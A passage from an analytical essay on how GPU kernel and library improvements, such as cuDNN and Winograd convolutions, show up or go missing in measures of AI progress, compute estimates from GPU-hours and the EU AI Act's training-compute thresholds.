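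These swings occur because new chips bring large speedups every year or two, while a library can improve several times in between. Hardware therefore accounts for more of the speedup in a period that ends just after a chip release than in one that ends just before it.

### Nvidia's combined figures

Nvidia usually advertised the combined gain. In *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the company had sped up the training of deep networks by a factor of 50 in three years. He credited improvements in GPU designs, system architecture, compilers and algorithms, but did not say how much each had contributed.

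The independent timings leave a large part of this figure unexplained. Better software made AlexNet up to 4.8 times faster on one Maxwell card, and moving from Kepler to Maxwell made it about twice as fast, for a combined speedup of roughly ten times. The remaining factor of five may come largely from using several GPUs at once. In Nvidia's July 2015 announcement of cuDNN 3, an engineer at Yahoo's Flickr reported that training one network took sixteen days on one Titan X and five days on four.

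*Deep Learning on GPUs* is more specific. It has a chart titled "5X in 2 years", which shows the speed of AlexNet training in Caffe at four points:

| Date on the chart | Card | Library |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | K40 | Caffe's own kernels |
| September 2014 | K40 | cuDNN 1 |
| July 2015 | M40 | cuDNN 3 |
| December 2015 | M40 | cuDNN 4 |

The first and last steps change only the library, but the middle step changes both the card and the library. If the card contributed the factor of 2.1 that soumith measured between a K40 and a Titan X, the software contributed the remaining factor of 2.4, or 54% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This share agrees well with the estimates from Microway's timings.

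The headline figure had grown further by 2017, when NVIDIA's *AI for Industry* advertised a gain of over 80 times in three years for GoogLeNet, although its chart covers only early 2015 to mid-2017. The first bar is one K80 with cuDNN 2, and the last is eight V100s with cuDNN 7. The extra cards account for a factor of up to eight. The remaining factor of about ten per card combines three new generations of chips (Maxwell, Pascal and Volta), lower precision and five newer versions of the library.

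## Where kernel improvements appear in measures of AI progress

If a new library makes training three times as fast with the same network, data and chips, whether the gain appears in a measure of AI progress depends on which term in run time = W / (r × e × P) the measure tracks. Several common measures don't show the gain because they track only W, the FLOP count of direct computation, or P, the chip's peak speed, and a better kernel changes neither.

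| Measure | If e triples | If r triples and e stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs to reach a fixed accuracy, counted from the network | no change | no change |
| Peak FLOPs per dollar | no change | no change |
| Utilisation, counting executed FLOPs | triples | no change |
| Utilisation, counting the network's FLOPs | triples | triples, and can exceed 100% |
| Time or cost to reach a fixed accuracy | falls to a third | falls to a third |

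Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a whole training run achieves.

### FLOPs for a fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the FLOPs needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They calculated training FLOPs by multiplying the FLOPs per training image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass over the training data) and by the number of epochs. A PyTorch tool counted the FLOPs per image from the network's layers, so the choice of kernel doesn't affect the result.

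At this rate, a threefold algorithmic gain takes a little over two years, but the measure leaves out a kernel gain of the same size. Hernandez and Brown listed better kernels and higher GPU utilisation among the reasons why their figure of 44 might be too low, so they seem to have regarded such gains as algorithmic progress they hadn't measured.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They too calculated each network's compute from its architecture, amount of data and number of epochs. They excluded re-implementations of older networks, partly because these might benefit from newer versions of cuDNN and cuBLAS. A faster library wouldn't have changed these FLOP counts,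 but the exclusion shows that the researchers wanted to keep such gains out.

Kernels can still affect these studies indirectly. With kernels three times as fast, a laboratory can perform three times as many FLOPs on the same cards in the same time, and the extra FLOPs count as compute scaling. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms and 35% to compute scaling. Better kernels probably account for some of that 35%.

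Hernandez and Brown's estimate of "effective compute" has the same problem. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold algorithmic gain, for a total of 7.5 million-fold. They split the 300,000 into Moore's law and a combined term for spending and parallel computing, with no term for kernels, so any growth from a higher e would be counted in the combined term.

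How much time a saving in FLOPs yields also depends on the quality of the kernels. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy in one eleventh of the epochs but needed 2.6 times as many FLOPs per epoch, so it used 4.3 times fewer FLOPs overall. In soumith's timings on a Maxwell Titan X, GoogLeNet took 5.7 times as long per image as AlexNet with the older kernels of Caffe and Torch, and 3.3 times as long with the best fp32 kernels of 2016. From these two sets of figures, we can estimate that GoogLeNet would have reached the target 1.9 times as fast as AlexNet with the old kernels and 3.3 times as fast with the new ones.

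### Peak speed per dollar

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Since 2023 this ratio has grown by about 49% a year, after inflation. Epoch AI takes the peak speeds from specification sheets and multiplies them by the number of bits in each number, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. It cautions that real performance depends heavily on software, among other things. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's data in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), similarly notes that software and algorithms often bring substantial speedups of their own.

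A threefold kernel speedup is worth as much to a user as 2.8 years of growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year, but it leaves that ratio unchanged. Kernel and hardware gains can also come at different times. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Libraries can keep improving during such slow periods, as cuDNN did between the releases of the Maxwell Titan X and the first Pascal cards.

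Peak speed can also understate progress in the chips themselves. cuDNN's first release ran 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast on a GTX 980 as on a K40, although the two cards have the same peak speed at boost clocks.

### Utilisation above 100%

Utilisation is the natural place to look for kernel gains because it rises with e, but it can be calculated in two ways, which give different results whenever r isn't 1. The first divides the FLOPs the chip executes by the maximum it could have executed in the same time, which gives e. The second divides the FLOPs the network would require by direct computation by the same maximum, which gives r × e. Engineers usually call this model FLOPs utilisation.

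On VGG's forward pass, the two calculations give quite different pictures of the same improvement:

| Kernel | Executed FLOPs / peak | Network's FLOPs / peak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nervana's direct kernel | 86% | 86% |
| Lavin and Gray's Winograd kernel | 64% | 135% |

The Winograd kernel was about 1.6 times as fast, but executed FLOPs alone would make it look like a step backwards. The other column has the right ratio, but its 135% includes multiplications that the kernel skipped, so it isn't a share of anything. The gap can be much larger with Fourier transforms, and fbfft reached about 500% on one layer with 9×9 filters.

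Some techniques lower r instead. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. A program that repeats the entire forward pass does as much arithmetic as four forward passes instead of three, so r falls to 0.75. Executed utilisation can stay high even though a quarter of the arithmetic is repeated.

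The network's FLOPs are the better numerator for comparing software on the same chip, because r × e determines the run time. Executed FLOPs are better for finding out how much room for improvement a kernel has left. A published utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which FLOP count it uses.

### Time and cost to reach a target

A contest called DAWNBench measured the time and cost of training a network to a set accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. They say this figure combines the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation.

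A threefold kernel gain would cut the cost to a third, whether it came from r or from e. DAWNBench's cost measure therefore includes the full effect of kernel improvements, but nobody can tell from the cost alone how much they contributed. The FLOPs needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of only 10 in the four years up to 2019, by Hernandez and Brown's count. As a rough bound, even if the winning entry used all of that saving, chips, prices and utilisation would still have to account for a factor of 18, unless the entrants found algorithmic shortcuts that the count doesn't cover.

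MLPerf, an industry benchmark that began in 2018, also times training runs to a fixed quality. Every entrant in its closed division must train the same model, which rules out most changes to the network, but entries can still differ in the number and type of chips as well as in software. Isolating the effect of the kernels requires comparing two entries that used the same chips with different software, as Johnson's VGG timings did for each of the two Titans.

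### Estimating a run's compute from GPU-hours

Developers often don't publish enough about a model's architecture and data for anyone else to count its FLOPs. Analysts can then estimate them from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. N, L and H are sometimes public, but U is usually a guess.

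One real case is an image generator with a billion parameters. The European Commission (2025) estimated its compute from the model's documentation, which gives 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 300 TFLOPS and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to

$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.08 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Now suppose, hypothetically, that the developer had trained the same model earlier, with kernels a third as efficient:

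| | True utilisation | GPU-hours | True FLOPs | Estimate at 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old kernels | 16.7% | 600,000 | 1.08 × 10²³ | 3.24 × 10²³ |
| New kernels | 50% | 200,000 | 1.08 × 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²³ |

An analyst who assumes 50% utilization for both runs overstates the first run's compute by a factor of three. The analyst would then conclude that the same model now needs only a third of the compute, and would probably call this algorithmic progress. A different fixed assumption wouldn't remove this false threefold drop, because it would change both estimates by the same factor.

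The estimate can instead be too low if the developer uses the new kernels to train for longer. At 600,000 GPU-hours and 50% utilisation, the true total is 3.24 × 10²³ FLOPs. An analyst who still assumes 16.7%, the correct figure for the earlier run, gets 1.08 × 10²³ and misses the growth altogether. According to Epoch AI (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, so a threefold error equals about eight months of growth.

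Fast algorithms also complicate the estimate. To recover the network's FLOPs for a run with Lavin and Gray's kernel, the analyst would have to set the utilization U to 135%, and few analysts would guess a value above 100%.

### Which operations count towards the EU's thresholds

These estimates have legal consequences in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOPs helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably soon pass the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose AI, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August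 2026, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate the number of training operations either with the hardware formula above, using the utilisation they achieved or expect, or by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each. For some large language models that use all their parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), the second method reduces to about 6 × parameters × training tokens. With either method, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

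The choice makes no difference for e as long as the developer knows the real utilisation, because better kernels raise U and lower the GPU-hours by the same factor, leaving their product unchanged. If the developer instead assumes a utilisation of 50%, the true figure has to lie between 35% and 65% to stay within the 30% margin. A threefold change in e, like the one in the example, far exceeds that margin.

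A gain in r can make the two methods give different results, because the Commission's annex doesn't specify whether utilisation means executed FLOPs or the network's FLOPs. If a convolutional model needed 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs by direct computation, a count from the model would put it above the 10²³ line. But if all of its layers ran with an r of 2.1, about what Lavin and Gray's kernel achieved, a count of executed FLOPs would give 0.7 × 10²³, which is below the line. Under that count, a change of kernels could move a model across the line without changing its abilities.

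The Commission also lets developers leave recomputed intermediate results out of the count, which brings the hardware count closer to the model count. It counts an operation the same at any precision, so switching to lower precision doesn't reduce the total. Neither rule settles how to count an algorithm that skips operations, although a count from the model seems closer to the threshold's purpose, which is to use compute as a rough sign of capability.

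In practice the gap is probably small for now. Language models spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication, where r is normally 1. Strassen's algorithm, the best-known fast method, replaces eight multiplications of matrix blocks with seven, so each round saves at most 12.5%. Two rounds save only 23%, which is within the Commission's margin. The gap is more likely to be a problem for image generators with many 3×3 convolutions.

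The thresholds also don't cap what a developer can do with a given number of chips. Tripling e doesn't change an existing model's total FLOPs, but it lets the same data centre reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in a third of the time. A regulator trying to spot such runs from chip purchases would therefore need a current estimate of utilisation.

### What recent studies include in algorithmic progress

Research on algorithmic progress has moved from image recognition to language models, but it still treats kernels inconsistently. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared how two designs improve with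 scale: the transformer, which current language models use, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, their results account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

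None of this includes kernel improvements, because Gundlach and colleagues measure FLOPs. They give FlashAttention, a fused kernel for attention (the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to each other), as an example of an advance that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Their measure probably also understates the transformer's speed advantage over the LSTM. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle, while a transformer processes a whole training text in parallel. Erdil and Besiroglu had already suggested that newer designs succeed partly because they rely on optimised matrix multiplication and other parallel steps.

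The omission matters more for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold from algorithmic progress, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law. Software made AlexNet 4.2 times faster in fp32 on a single Maxwell card in far less than a decade. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly half of the 20-fold gain. Images and language aren't directly comparable, but a kernel gain of this size would be significant relative to the other figures.

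A second study from the same group, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), includes the effect of kernel improvements without mentioning kernels. It tracked the price of running language models at a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was a factor of about three per year.

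They describe this remainder as a reduction in the operations needed for a task. But a company with a more efficient kernel can serve the same model on fewer chips and charge less without reducing the number of operations. Some of the threefold annual gain may therefore come from e, but how much is unclear because prices alone can't separate the two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity. Economists attribute to productivity whatever growth in output they can't explain by growth in inputs. Similarly, AI researchers attribute to algorithms whatever growth in capabilities they can't explain by growth in training compute. Kernel gains count as growth in compute if researchers measure compute in FLOPs counted from the model, but as algorithmic progress if they measure it in GPU-hours,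 peak FLOPs or dollars.

### One-off gains or recurring ones

If the main measures of AI progress leave out kernels, it matters whether the effect of kernels keeps growing. One simple argument is that it can't, because efficiency can't exceed 100% and Gray's direct kernels had already passed 90%. Even if a field raised its efficiency from 10% to 100% over a decade, that would add only 26% a year, about half the current growth in chip performance per dollar, and the gain would then stop. On this view, the kernel improvements from 2013 to 2016 were software catching up with what the hardware could already do.

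The other side points out that each new generation of chips raises peak speed, and old kernels usually reach a smaller share of the new peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips, while memory bandwidth doubled only every 4 years. At those rates, the number of FLOPs a kernel must perform per byte to keep the cores busy doubles about every five and a half years. The same kernel can therefore be limited by arithmetic on one chip and by memory bandwidth on a later one.

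*Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) profiled language models on three generations of GPUs and found that the newest was often the least well used, because its attention kernel didn't use the extra capability to generate text faster. Kernels written by AI systems also transfer poorly between GPUs. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on an A100, compared with 76% on an L20.

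Both arguments can be right, because gains that recur don't necessarily accumulate. Imagine three generations of chips, each with three times the peak speed of the last. Kernels reach 30% of peak when a chip comes out and 75% after a few years of tuning:

| Chip | Peak (TFLOPS) | Speed at release (TFLOPS) | Speed after tuning (TFLOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Second | 30 | 9 | 22.5 |
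| Third | 90 | 27 | 67.5 |

Programmers make their kernels 2.5 times as fast on each of the three chips. Multiplying these gains gives almost 16, but speed rises only ninefold from the first tuned kernel to the last, exactly as much as the peak, because e falls back to its untuned value on each new chip. A user who moves from the tuned first chip to the untuned second one gets a speedup of just 1.2, and gets the rest of the threefold hardware gain only when the kernels are tuned for the second chip.

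In the long run, then, work on e mostly lets users get the gains that the specification sheets already list. It adds little to the growth rate over several generations, but over two or three years it can be the largest part of the improvement a user sees. This is a good reason to include kernels in an account of 2013 to 2016 and to avoid extrapolating a rate measured in those years.

Arithmetic reduction can raise r above 1, and a new chip doesn't automatically undo that gain, but the gain applies only to a particular operation. Winograd's saving depends on small filters, so a network without them gets no benefit. According to *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, transformers made up 76% of the models deployed on TPUs, Google's AI chips, in 2026. For most of the arithmetic in transformers, r is 1 again.
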